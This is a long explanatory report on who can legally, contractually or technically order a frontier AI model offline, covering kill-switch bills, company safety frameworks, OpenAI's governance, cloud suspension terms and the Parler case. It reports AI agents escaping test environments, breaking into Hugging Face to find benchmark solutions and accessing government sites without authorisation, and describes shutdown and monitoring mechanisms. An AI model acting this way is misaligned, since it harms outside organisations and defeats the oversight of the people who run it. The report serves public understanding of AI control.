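# Legal and contractual authority to order a frontier AI system offline

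## What does it mean to order an AI system offline?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A few companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most people use them over the internet, so whoever controls the connection or the machines running the model can cut off their access. In 2026, American politicians began to argue about who should have that power. The US government took two of Anthropic's Claude models offline in June. In July, Representative Ted Lieu introduced a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which had not left committee by mid-September. In November, Governor Gavin Newsom of California released recommendations that would let state officials order an emergency shutdown, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt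 dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). State legislators would still have to turn the recommendations into law.

A model in public use has many shutdown controls, which are held by different companies and do different things. The popular term "kill switch" suggests there is only one.

### How a model reaches its users

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Weights stored on a disk do nothing until a server loads them into its chips and computes an answer to each request, a step engineers call inference. Stopping a model therefore means stopping inference everywhere it happens. The developer of a closed-weight model sells access to the model without giving customers the weights. A customer's software sends a request to the developer's API, the interface through which outside programs reach the model, and gets text or code back.

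Developers also sell through the large cloud companies, where big customers already have accounts, security rules and spending commitments. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* describes two separate products on Amazon Web Services (AWS). With the Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon handles login and billing, while Anthropic operates the service and processes the data outside Amazon's boundary. With Claude on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's own catalogue of models, AWS processes the data and keeps it inside its boundary. Anthropic can presumably stop the first product much as it would its own API, but stopping the second probably requires AWS to act, or at least to cooperate. The Google arrangement looks more like Bedrock. Google Cloud offers Claude as a managed service and keeps it available by handling computing capacity, load balancing and failover, the automatic switch to working machines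 when others break down.

An order that covers "the model in Europe" has to specify whether it means the servers there or the users there. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* explains that customers who buy Claude through a cloud can choose between two kinds of connection. A regional endpoint keeps storage and processing inside a chosen region, while a global endpoint sends each request to whichever region has spare capacity. Users in a country may therefore still have access after its servers are switched off, and those servers may keep running for users elsewhere after local users are cut off.

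The building that houses the cloud service, with its power and network lines, may belong to yet another company. There may also be resellers between the cloud service and the user. For example, Anthropic's page lists OpenRouter, which gives its own users access to many developers' models, as a customer of the Claude Platform on AWS. A user can therefore be several contracts away from the company that trained the model.

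The developer of an open-weight model has no connection to cut, because anyone can download the weights and run them on any sufficiently powerful computer. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) examines how a developer could restrict a model already in use, but it covers only models accessed through an interface and calls the same restrictions largely unenforceable for open ones. A closed model can end up in the same position if its weights are stolen or leaked. In one of the paper's fictional scenarios, the leaked weights of one company's model help attackers defeat the safeguards on another's.

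A developer can also lose operational control without a leak. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley et al., 2026), describes a hypothetical developer that licenses closed weights to a mid-sized firm for private use. The firm adapts the model for commercial cyber operations and runs it in leased space at a shared data centre. The licence governs what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no means of switching off the resulting agent. Keeping a model "closed-weight" therefore limits who may have a copy without guaranteeing that the developer can reach every copy.

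### Use inside the developer

Providing a public service is only part of what a developer does with a model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available for use exclusively within the organisation that developed it. Such a system is already in use, for example to write code, analyse data or help design its successor. Companies often run these systems with fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and may let them read private code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. Outsiders see little of this unless the company chooses to disclose it, because internal systems produce almost none of the user complaints, press coverage and independent tests that public products do.

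An order that only removes a model from sale can leave its most powerful configuration running inside the company. Whether a rule about "deployment" covers this internal use depends on its wording. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 primer on internal deployment, concluded that in most cases "deploy" can cover more than public or commercial release, and some definitions mention internal use outright. A broad reading is therefore possible but open to dispute, which could delay an urgent shutdown.

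### What "offline" can mean

People who speak of taking a model offline may have any of the following acts in mind.

| Act | What stops | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a group of users | Access for particular accounts, companies or countries | The service for everyone else |
| Throttling | Use above a set rate | The same service, more slowly |
| Suspending all access | Every outside use | The developer's own internal use |
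| Stopping internal deployment | Use by the developer's staff and internal agents | The public service, unless someone suspends it too |
| Ending a training run | Work on a new model or version | Every model already in service |
| Deleting weights | That copy, permanently | Any copy held elsewhere |

Most published schemes arrange such measures by severity. O'Brien and his co-authors start with blocking individual users, then move through limits on frequency, capabilities and types of use to shutdown, which itself covers several distinct acts. A company can pull the model from the market, cut power to the machines that host it, destroy the model and its data, or bar redeployment until an independent reviewer approves. They add that a company may also have to pull earlier versions if it is unclear whether going back to one would fix the problem. An order that names only one version could therefore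 leave the fault in place.

The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported in *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* that California's plan would have companies prepare to halt training runs, disable autonomous agents and restrict access, in coordination with cloud providers. According to the plan, however, models already running on independent outside servers are hard to stop.

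Deletion deserves particular care because it is the only act in the table that nobody can undo without another copy. O'Brien and his co-authors count destruction as a form of shutdown, but the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would require a company under an emergency order to preserve the weights and the records of the system's activity. Investigators would presumably want both, and so would a company hoping to restore service after a mistaken order. Two officials calling for a "shutdown" could therefore disagree about whether to delete or preserve the weights.

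The breadth of a shutdown matters as much as its severity. In *AI Kill Switches*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) note that a network intervention can block one address or many, and a hardware intervention can disconnect a single chip or a whole data centre. Broader interventions cut off service to more bystanders. O'Brien and colleagues recount that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay within 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica within three days. These early withdrawals were fairly easy because hardly anyone had come to rely on either system. O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would hesitate to withdraw a model once customers had built businesses on it, and the models of 2026 are much more deeply embedded than Tay or Galactica were.

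### Right, ability and compulsion

Much of the confusion about kill switches comes from failing to distinguish between the right to stop a model, the technical ability to stop it, and the power to make someone else stop it.

A company has the right to stop a model if doing so would not breach a legal duty to anyone. A developer usually writes its customer terms with this in mind, and O'Brien and his co-authors advised developers to state in their contracts that customers must expect such restrictions. A data-centre operator is in a weaker position. It is able to cut the power to a tenant's servers, but its right to do so depends on what it promised the tenant.

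Taking an AI system offline can be technically very simple. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told the journalist Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, that stopping a local system may only require unplugging a cable, but he considered doing the same across the world almost impossible. Large companies run their models on many machines. One example of the engineering involved is the system OpenAI announced in November 2026 for stopping models on its research computers. Each research job gets an identification number from a central service. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the inference software checks that number and refuses if someone has ordered the job to stop. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, output stops within 35 seconds of the decision to intervene. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the delay comes from a cache, a temporary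 store of recent authorisations that spares the central service from answering every query afresh. If the central service fails, the software refuses every request.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the 35 seconds start only when the stop instruction arrives, after someone or something has noticed the trouble and decided to act, and that OpenAI has published no independent test results. Noticing and deciding may well be the slow part. The system also covers only research. OpenAI's public service is more centralised and, by the company's account, already had its own means of taking models down. The figure is therefore good evidence that a developer can build a fast stop for its internal work, but it is not evidence about the copies that Amazon or Google serve.

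Control Room also gives no one outside OpenAI a say in its use. That would take a power to compel the company, which recent proposals treat separately from the ability to shut a system down. The House bill would require large developers to maintain the means to stop inference, cut off user access and shut a system down. Another part of the bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to use those means after a serious incident. California's recommendations are divided the same way. According to Jefferson Public Radio, one would have developers demonstrate that they can shut models down, and another would let state officials order a shutdown when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. A legislature could enact either measure alone, but a developer required only to maintain a switch could choose not to use it, and an official with only the power to give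 orders might order a shutdown that no one at the company knew how to carry out.

An official with the power to order a shutdown must also direct the order to the right recipient. Feldgoise and colleagues call whoever has technical control at a given point the "intervention owner", and stress that this need not be the developer. The official would have to know where the incident originates, which mechanism would end it with the least disruption, who controls that mechanism and how to reach them. Colgan and colleagues describe a sequence of possible steps. Developers and cloud companies can cut a system's network access or revoke its credentials, and a developer can shut down the model itself. If that fails, the next steps fall to the data-centre operator, then to the companies that carry internet traffic, and finally to the electricity utility. Each successive step involves people who know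 less about the model and whose measures affect more bystanders.

All of this would matter less if companies that can shut down their AI systems could be relied on to do so. Vermeer doubts that they can, because a company that shuts down a system loses money and falls behind its competitors, even where the switch is trivial to build. His doubt is reasonable but unproven as a general rule, since companies do sometimes withdraw their own products. It is strongest when the evidence for a shutdown is ambiguous and the product is profitable.

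### Where the authority comes from

The power to make someone else stop a model can rest on a contract, a statute or a court order.

Contractual authority comes from an agreement and binds the parties who made it, on the conditions they wrote down. It can be the quickest route because a party can use a clause without first getting a judge's permission. If the other side thinks the clause did not apply, it can sue afterwards. Several agreements may cover the same model. According to AWS's *Regional availability by models*, customers who want to use certain models in GovCloud, AWS's separate region for US government work, must first accept the model's own licence agreement, in addition to their dealings with AWS. Someone outside all these contracts, such as a hospital under attack by another party's AI agent, normally cannot invoke any of them.

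Statutory authority comes from legislation. It lets an official give orders to companies that never agreed to take them, but only if the law covers those companies and the circumstances. The House bill, for instance, would apply to developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue from AI. An order would require a finding that one of the incidents listed in the bill had occurred, so concern about a model would not be enough. Much of the argument over any such law is about these conditions, since loose ones make abuse easier but strict ones may delay an order until it is too late.

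A court can order an AI system offline only if somebody brings a case and shows a legal ground, which may itself lie in a contract or a statute. The relevant order is an injunction, which tells a party to do something or to stop doing it. The fastest and shortest kind is a temporary restraining order. Asking a court to stop a model is different from asking it to hold someone responsible for past harm, though one case can include both. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, and winning on that question would not by itself switch anything off. Colgan and his co-authors still regard the courts as the realistic route in the United States when private firms refuse to act, but they warn that a court order against a data-centre operator would take time.

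### A Friday evening

Suppose a developer in San Francisco serves a closed-weight model to customers in the United States and the European Union, through its own API and three clouds. At 6 p.m. on a Friday, 3 a.m. Saturday in Brussels, a customer's security team reports that agents running on the model have been using passwords nobody gave them and entering systems outside their assignment. The developer's engineers examine the same logs and blame a badly configured test. Two outside experts review the evidence and disagree. The agents may be gaining access to more systems by the hour, but a shutdown would cut off thousands of businesses, possibly over a false alarm. Management does not want to stop the model, which is still running on the API and all three clouds.

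## Who inside a developer can withdraw a model?

Few people inside a developer can overrule managers who refuse to withdraw a model, and those few draw most of their powers from documents the company wrote itself. Leading developers publish safety frameworks, policies that set out which dangerous abilities the company tests for, what safeguards each ability requires and who signs off. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, agreed to publish such frameworks. FE News' *Historic first as companies across the globe agree safety commitments* reports that they also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists conditions for halting development among the frameworks' shared features in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. However,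 the frameworks deal mostly with decisions made before release and contain much less about withdrawing a model that customers already use.

### OpenAI's chief executive and the group that advises him

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates the final decision on whether to release a model, including the authority to accept any risk that remains after safeguards. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the test results and makes recommendations. The chief executive appoints its members for one-year terms, picks its chair, and can decide without it. The framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". In an emergency, the group can speed up its review while its chair works with the chief executive on an immediate response, but the group cannot stop a model on its own.

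OpenAI's framework is strictest about models at its "Critical" level. In cybersecurity, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. OpenAI must then halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard, so it has a good deal of control over how long the halt lasts, although the framework also requires adequate safeguards throughout development.

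OpenAI's commitment is weaker for a model already in service. If there is reasonable evidence that safeguards are failing, OpenAI commits to checking that evidence and reviewing whether the safeguards are sufficient, but it does not promise to suspend the model in the meantime.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and EU rules, adds that the company will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and that response teams will contain safety incidents where necessary. For EU purposes, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversees these risks. The document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework on who decides.

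The quality of the advisory group's work is limited by the quality of the staff work it receives. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

### The committee that can overrule him

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised so that a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a public mission in its charter). The attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, agreed not to object to the plan, subject to conditions. Several of these conditions concern the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee.

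The committee can order mitigation measures "up to and including halting the release" of a model or system, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The memorandum signed by the California Attorney General (2025) includes the same power and describes it as one the committee already had. Earlier that year, OpenAI (2025) had described it more modestly, as the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were resolved.

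It is less clear whether the power covers a model already on sale. "Halting the release" most naturally means stopping a launch. To withdraw a live model, the committee could cite the broader phrase "mitigation measures" and its authority to oversee deployment. Management could reply that "up to and including" makes halting a release the most the committee can demand. The full board has a stronger claim, because the Preparedness Framework lets it reverse a decision by the chief executive or order a different course.

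The conditions are also meant to keep the committee independent. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the for-profit company's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. Under the California memorandum, a contract between the nonprofit and the company must give the committee an effective right of approval over the company's safety and security actions. On those matters the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. If they don't, the nonprofit can remove them.

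How much this means in practice depends on the people involved. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had campaigned against the restructuring, pointed out in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* that the two boards were identical except for Kolter, which made the power to hire and fire directors much less useful. The conditions gave OpenAI a year to find at least one more director who would serve only the nonprofit. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Not For Private Gain, the campaign Hedley worked with, was less critical in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). It judged the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but substantially better than the company's first proposal,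 and counted the power to halt a release among the most important gains.

An outsider can enforce some of these conditions, which is not true of an ordinary company policy. Under the California memorandum, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, and California could sue if it didn't. OpenAI must also give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control over the company.

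The memorandum does not let the attorney general halt a model, and it gives no rights to customers or to people an AI agent has harmed. If the committee reviewed the logs that Friday evening and decided to leave the model running, the attorney general could argue that the directors had neglected their duty to the mission. That case would be hard to win quickly, particularly with outside experts divided on the evidence.

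### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

Anthropic's counterpart is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the version in force until February 2026, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model with dangerous capabilities could go ahead. Before deploying it, they had to share their decision and the evidence behind it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and the trust's special class of shares lets it elect a majority of the directors. The trust can therefore influence decisions about a model by electing more cautious directors, but this is a slow way to stop one.

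Version 3 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company dropped that pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic now relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports, which let outsiders criticise its decisions but not reverse them.

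OpenAI's framework also allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the change will not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are fairly demanding, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

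Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework assigns approval to internal bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council. Google's senior management can presumably overrule these bodies, since they are part of the company. Under Meta's framework of the same year, Meta would stop developing a model that it considered a critical risk. xAI's framework provided for temporarily shutting down a system if the company judged that keeping it running would make a catastrophe materially more likely.

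Customers and the general public have no obvious way to enforce these policies. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, and the state's attorney general can seek a fine if they do not. The fine may discourage further breaches, but it does not take a model offline.

### The pauses of 2026

Events in the summer and autumn of 2026 tested these arrangements. In July, OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well AI agents exploit software flaws. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse requests. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the agents used a previously unknown flaw to reach a machine with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models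 and datasets, might have the benchmark's solutions, and broke into its systems. OpenAI says it concluded only on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, that its agents were probably responsible. Altman had full authority to stop the agents throughout, but nobody had told him of any need to do so.

OpenAI responded by pausing all frontier-model work in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company later restored a narrower, more secure way of running code and then assessed each job before letting it resume. The pause therefore ended at different times for different projects.

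Another pause followed within weeks. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model that it said had played no part in the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited both the breach and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. The company had stopped reinforcement learning (a trial-and-error stage of training) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer, until 28 August. Altman explained the decision publicly, and EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*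 quotes no other decision-maker.

OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra. Help Net Security reports that some training and evaluation already met the new standards, while a significant number of jobs waited for more secure environments. That is consistent with a narrow reading of the framework's rule to "halt further development" of Critical models, under which OpenAI may carry on once it has specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI also wrote in the framework that it expected to update it before any model became Critical. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was still preparing the new version in mid-August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* formally placed the model at the Critical level on 1 September, and the release to selected customers began two days later.

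In September, an OpenAI model in training reached the live internet by exploiting a misconfiguration in DNS, the internet's address system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitors flagged the problem within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), it then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) instead links the pause to the company's disclosure that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. OpenAI set no end date and promised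 to resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards.

On 28 September, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Associated Press reports that the company's researchers had raised security concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, that this had to be balanced against unauthorised behaviour, and that this version "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, still cited it as an example of a model held back.

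Anthropic also paused some of its work. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, announced that the company had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Its public Claude service continued. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* says that by late September Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got out of test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Under the company's usual division of responsibilities, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would presumably have made the decision to pause this work.

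In all of these cases, management appears to have agreed to the pause. There is no public sign that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee forced a pause on an unwilling chief executive, or that Anthropic's trust intervened. The committee may well have influenced events in private, since executives who know it can block a release have good reason to satisfy it beforehand.

### A default in favour of stopping

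The most useful change of the summer may have been a rule for staff much lower in the hierarchy. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's expanded monitoring sends likely violations of critical security boundaries to the safety, security and research teams. The company expects those teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The rule covers reinforcement learning and tool-based evaluations for models at least as capable as Sol, and all tool use by Astra.

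In the Friday-evening example, people disagree and the model keeps running because nobody has proved that it should stop. Under the 30-minute rule, the same uncertainty would lead to a pause. OpenAI has published no equivalent rule for its public service, where a false alarm would cut off paying customers as well as its own researchers.

OpenAI also ran the records of the Hugging Face attack through the new monitors. According to Business Today, the monitors in that test alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself on an incident it had already studied in detail, and a new kind of escape could be harder to spot.

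### What the White House accord adds

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page safety agreement. Some reports call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's preferred term for AI. The text quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and appears to be the same document.

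Under the accord, each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and to hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess it too. An independent committee of the board must receive their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. OpenAI already had such a committee. At companies without one, the accord would at least give worried employees and auditors someone other than the chief executive to report to. But the accord does not expressly give the committee power to stop a model, so a company could meet its terms with a committee much weaker than OpenAI's.

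Trump described the accord as morally binding, and Infosecurity Magazine notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. However, the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could act against a company that broke such a public promise. Cato also welcomes companies' freedom to choose their own auditors, though this could encourage them to choose lenient ones. In a later commentary, Cato complained that nobody had named an agency to judge compliance or defined what would count as a breach.

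BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that ten developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a declaration in Paris that November committing them to shut down their systems when things go wrong. Google and Meta had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promise.

### Does commercial pressure make these powers unreliable?

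Helen Toner's comments support Vermeer's worry that companies will not use their own switches. Toner was on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman in November 2023, though he returned within days. In WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), she called the delay of OpenAI's latest model a good decision. But she also described the leading developers as locked in a race and questioned whether the public could trust a company to handle risk properly with "a competitor breathing down their neck".

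OpenAI's actions in 2026 are good evidence against the strongest version of this worry, because a company that cared only about staying ahead would probably have done less. OpenAI repeatedly stopped valuable work and held back a product that was close to release. Its tighter security requirements caused significant costs and delays, according to Help Net Security, and the new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

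But the pauses were easier than the decision in the Friday-evening example. They affected training, internal research and an unreleased model, so no customer lost a service it depended on. Most followed embarrassing incidents that were already public or soon would be, and OpenAI announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra a day before AI executives were due to meet the president. Executives who paused under those conditions may not pause when the evidence is ambiguous, the model is earning billions of dollars and only a few employees know about the problem. Anthropic's dropped pledge is a further reason for doubt, because a company with a strong reputation for caution was unwilling to promise to stop regardless of what its competitors did.

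More than 1,200 employees of frontier developers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI development. According to The Decoder, they warned that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down on its own. They disagreed on the remedy. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted developers to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis.

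## Can a cloud provider cut off an AI developer?

The standard contracts of the three largest cloud companies, AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, let them suspend an AI developer, often immediately, without proving that the developer meant any harm. However, the largest developers probably don't rent their computers on standard terms, and cutting one off would stop far more than a single model.

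### What the standard terms allow

A cloud contract consists of several documents. The main agreement sets out when the provider may suspend or end the service, an acceptable-use policy lists forbidden uses, and additional terms cover AI. The table compares AWS's customer agreement (2026), Microsoft's product terms and Google Cloud's terms of service (2025), along with their attached policies.

| | AWS | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
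|---|---|---|---|
| Main grounds for suspension | Security risk to AWS or anyone else; possible harm to other customers; possible legal liability; fraud; material breach; non-payment; insolvency | Breach of the acceptable-use policy or, for AI services, of a separate code of conduct | Breach of the acceptable-use policy or other restrictions; protection of the service or its customers; suspected intruders; legal compliance; late payment |
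| Notice | Suspension can start as soon as AWS gives notice | Reasonable notice, unless Microsoft believes it must act immediately | 24 hours to correct a breach of the acceptable-use policy; none required on most other grounds |
| Who judges first | AWS, which must decide reasonably | Microsoft, which needs a reasonable basis when it limits AI services | Google, which needs a reasonable belief on some grounds |
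| Stored data | No right to delete merely because of a suspension; 30 days' retention after an ordinary termination | A separate data protection addendum applies | Customers lose access to a suspended project, and to their data when the contract ends |
| AI-specific terms | Responsible AI Policy for AI services that AWS provides | Code of conduct, with automated checks for violations | Prohibited-use policy, with automated checks and possible logging of prompts |

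All three contracts let the provider suspend a customer before hearing the customer's objections. AWS has the most freedom because it need not find that anyone broke a rule. It may suspend a customer if it reasonably judges that the customer's activity "could" expose AWS or anyone else to liability. Google Cloud customers can appeal to Google, which aims to answer most appeals within two business days.

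Google's 24-hour period may protect customers less than it appears to. Another clause forbids customers from using the service in breach of the acceptable-use policy, and Google can immediately suspend anyone who breaks that clause. Google could therefore treat almost any breach of the policy as grounds for immediate suspension. A customer would argue that this reading makes the 24-hour period meaningless, and a court might agree.

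AWS has a slower procedure for prohibited content. Under its service terms, AWS (2026) normally gives a customer two business days to remove such content before it acts, but it can act sooner if the content is illegal or threatens its services, or if a government orders or requests it. A developer might rely on this delay, since the weights it stores with AWS are part of its content and the service terms override the main agreement if they conflict. AWS would presumably answer that the problem was the model's behaviour, which falls under its power to suspend immediately.

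AWS and Google can each take the more drastic step of ending the contract, for any reason, with 30 days' notice. AWS can also end it immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities". Because a request is enough, an official with no legal power to shut down a model might still persuade AWS to drop its developer. When AWS terminates to comply with the law or such a request, or because of a breach, it does not promise to keep the customer's data for the usual 30 days. The developer could then lose the weights and activity records that the House bill would require it to preserve, unless another copy existed.

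### Harm that nobody intended

Most acceptable-use policies address customers who do something forbidden. They apply less clearly when a model breaks into another company's systems during what its developer believes is a harmless test.

AWS has the clearest authority to cut off an AI developer, because its customer agreement lets it suspend any use that poses a security risk to a third party, whatever the customer intended. Customers are also responsible for all activity under their accounts, including activity they did not authorise. The AWS (2021) acceptable-use policy separately forbids customers to violate the security of any network or computer, or to let others do so. When judging a violation, AWS may consider the customer's ability and willingness to comply, including its systems for preventing misuse. A developer with good monitoring and a quick response might therefore keep its service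 after an incident for which AWS might cut off a careless one.

Microsoft forbids customers to "try to gain unauthorized access" to other systems. A developer could argue that this rule doesn't cover a break-in it did not intend. But the same policy also forbids violating the rights of others and using the service in a way the law prohibits, and those broader rules probably cover an unintended break-in. If Microsoft suspended the developer under them, it would have to limit the suspension to what was reasonably necessary.

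Google's power to act immediately for safety reasons is narrower, since it protects only Google's own services, its customers and their users, and not, for example, a hospital with no connection to Google Cloud. To protect that hospital, Google would have to rely on its acceptable-use policy, in which customers agree not to violate other people's legal rights (Google Cloud, 2025), or on restrictions elsewhere in the contract. Google apparently extended those restrictions to AI agents in October 2026, according to a machine-written summary in ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*. The change would help Google act against a customer whose agent broke the rules, but depending on how Google defines an agent, it may not cover every agent running on a rented server.

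Cloud providers' AI-specific policies add little to their power to cut off a developer. The AWS (2025) Responsible AI Policy bans intentional deception, deliberate evasion of safety filters, and lethal weapons that act without human authorisation. It covers AI services that AWS provides, including other companies' models, so it clearly binds a business that uses Claude through Bedrock. It is much less clear whether it binds a developer running its own model on ordinary rented servers.

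The hospital, as an outsider to all these contracts, can only report the abuse and hope that the cloud company acts.

### Parler and the court's refusal to intervene

The best-known American test of these clauses involved Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump that had used AWS since 2018. In the weeks around the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, AWS sent Parler 98 examples of posts that it said encouraged violence. On Saturday 9 January, AWS told Parler that it would suspend its account just before midnight on Sunday, Pacific time. AWS said it had no confidence that Parler could remove such posts quickly enough, but offered to preserve Parler's data and help it move elsewhere.

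Parler went offline and sued on Monday. It asked the federal court in Seattle to order AWS to restore the service, arguing that the contract entitled it to 30 days to correct any breach. It also accused AWS of conspiring with Twitter to remove a competitor and of interfering with its business.

Judge Barbara Rothstein refused the injunction on 21 January. On the contract, she pointed to the clause right after the one Parler relied on. It let AWS terminate without waiting 30 days whenever it had the right to suspend, which it had if Parler or its users were in breach. Parler had not denied being in breach. Older AWS terms also required a customer to suspend a user's access immediately on learning that the user had caused a violation.

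The judge found the evidence that AWS had conspired with Twitter very weak. Parler argued that it might not survive without AWS, but she rejected the idea that the public interest favoured making AWS host violent content. Parler returned with another hosting company in mid-February, after about five weeks offline.

*Parler v. Amazon Web Services* is a strong precedent for a cloud company whose customer has plainly broken the rules and failed to fix the problem. It is weaker for the Friday-evening example, where the developer denies that its model is dangerous and outside experts disagree. AWS can still suspend a customer immediately, but its current contract now lets it terminate on the same grounds only if the customer cannot remedy the problem or has not done so within 30 days of the suspension. Under these terms, Parler would have had a better argument against termination, but the suspension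 would still have taken it offline that Sunday night.

Parler was also easier to move to another cloud company than a frontier developer would be, because it needed ordinary servers, which many companies rent out. A frontier developer needs large numbers of AI chips, and another cloud company may have none to spare.

### Microsoft and the Israeli defence ministry

Microsoft made a much narrower cut in September 2025. On 6 August, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure on a huge scale. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to help investigate. A Microsoft review published in May had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken the company's terms.

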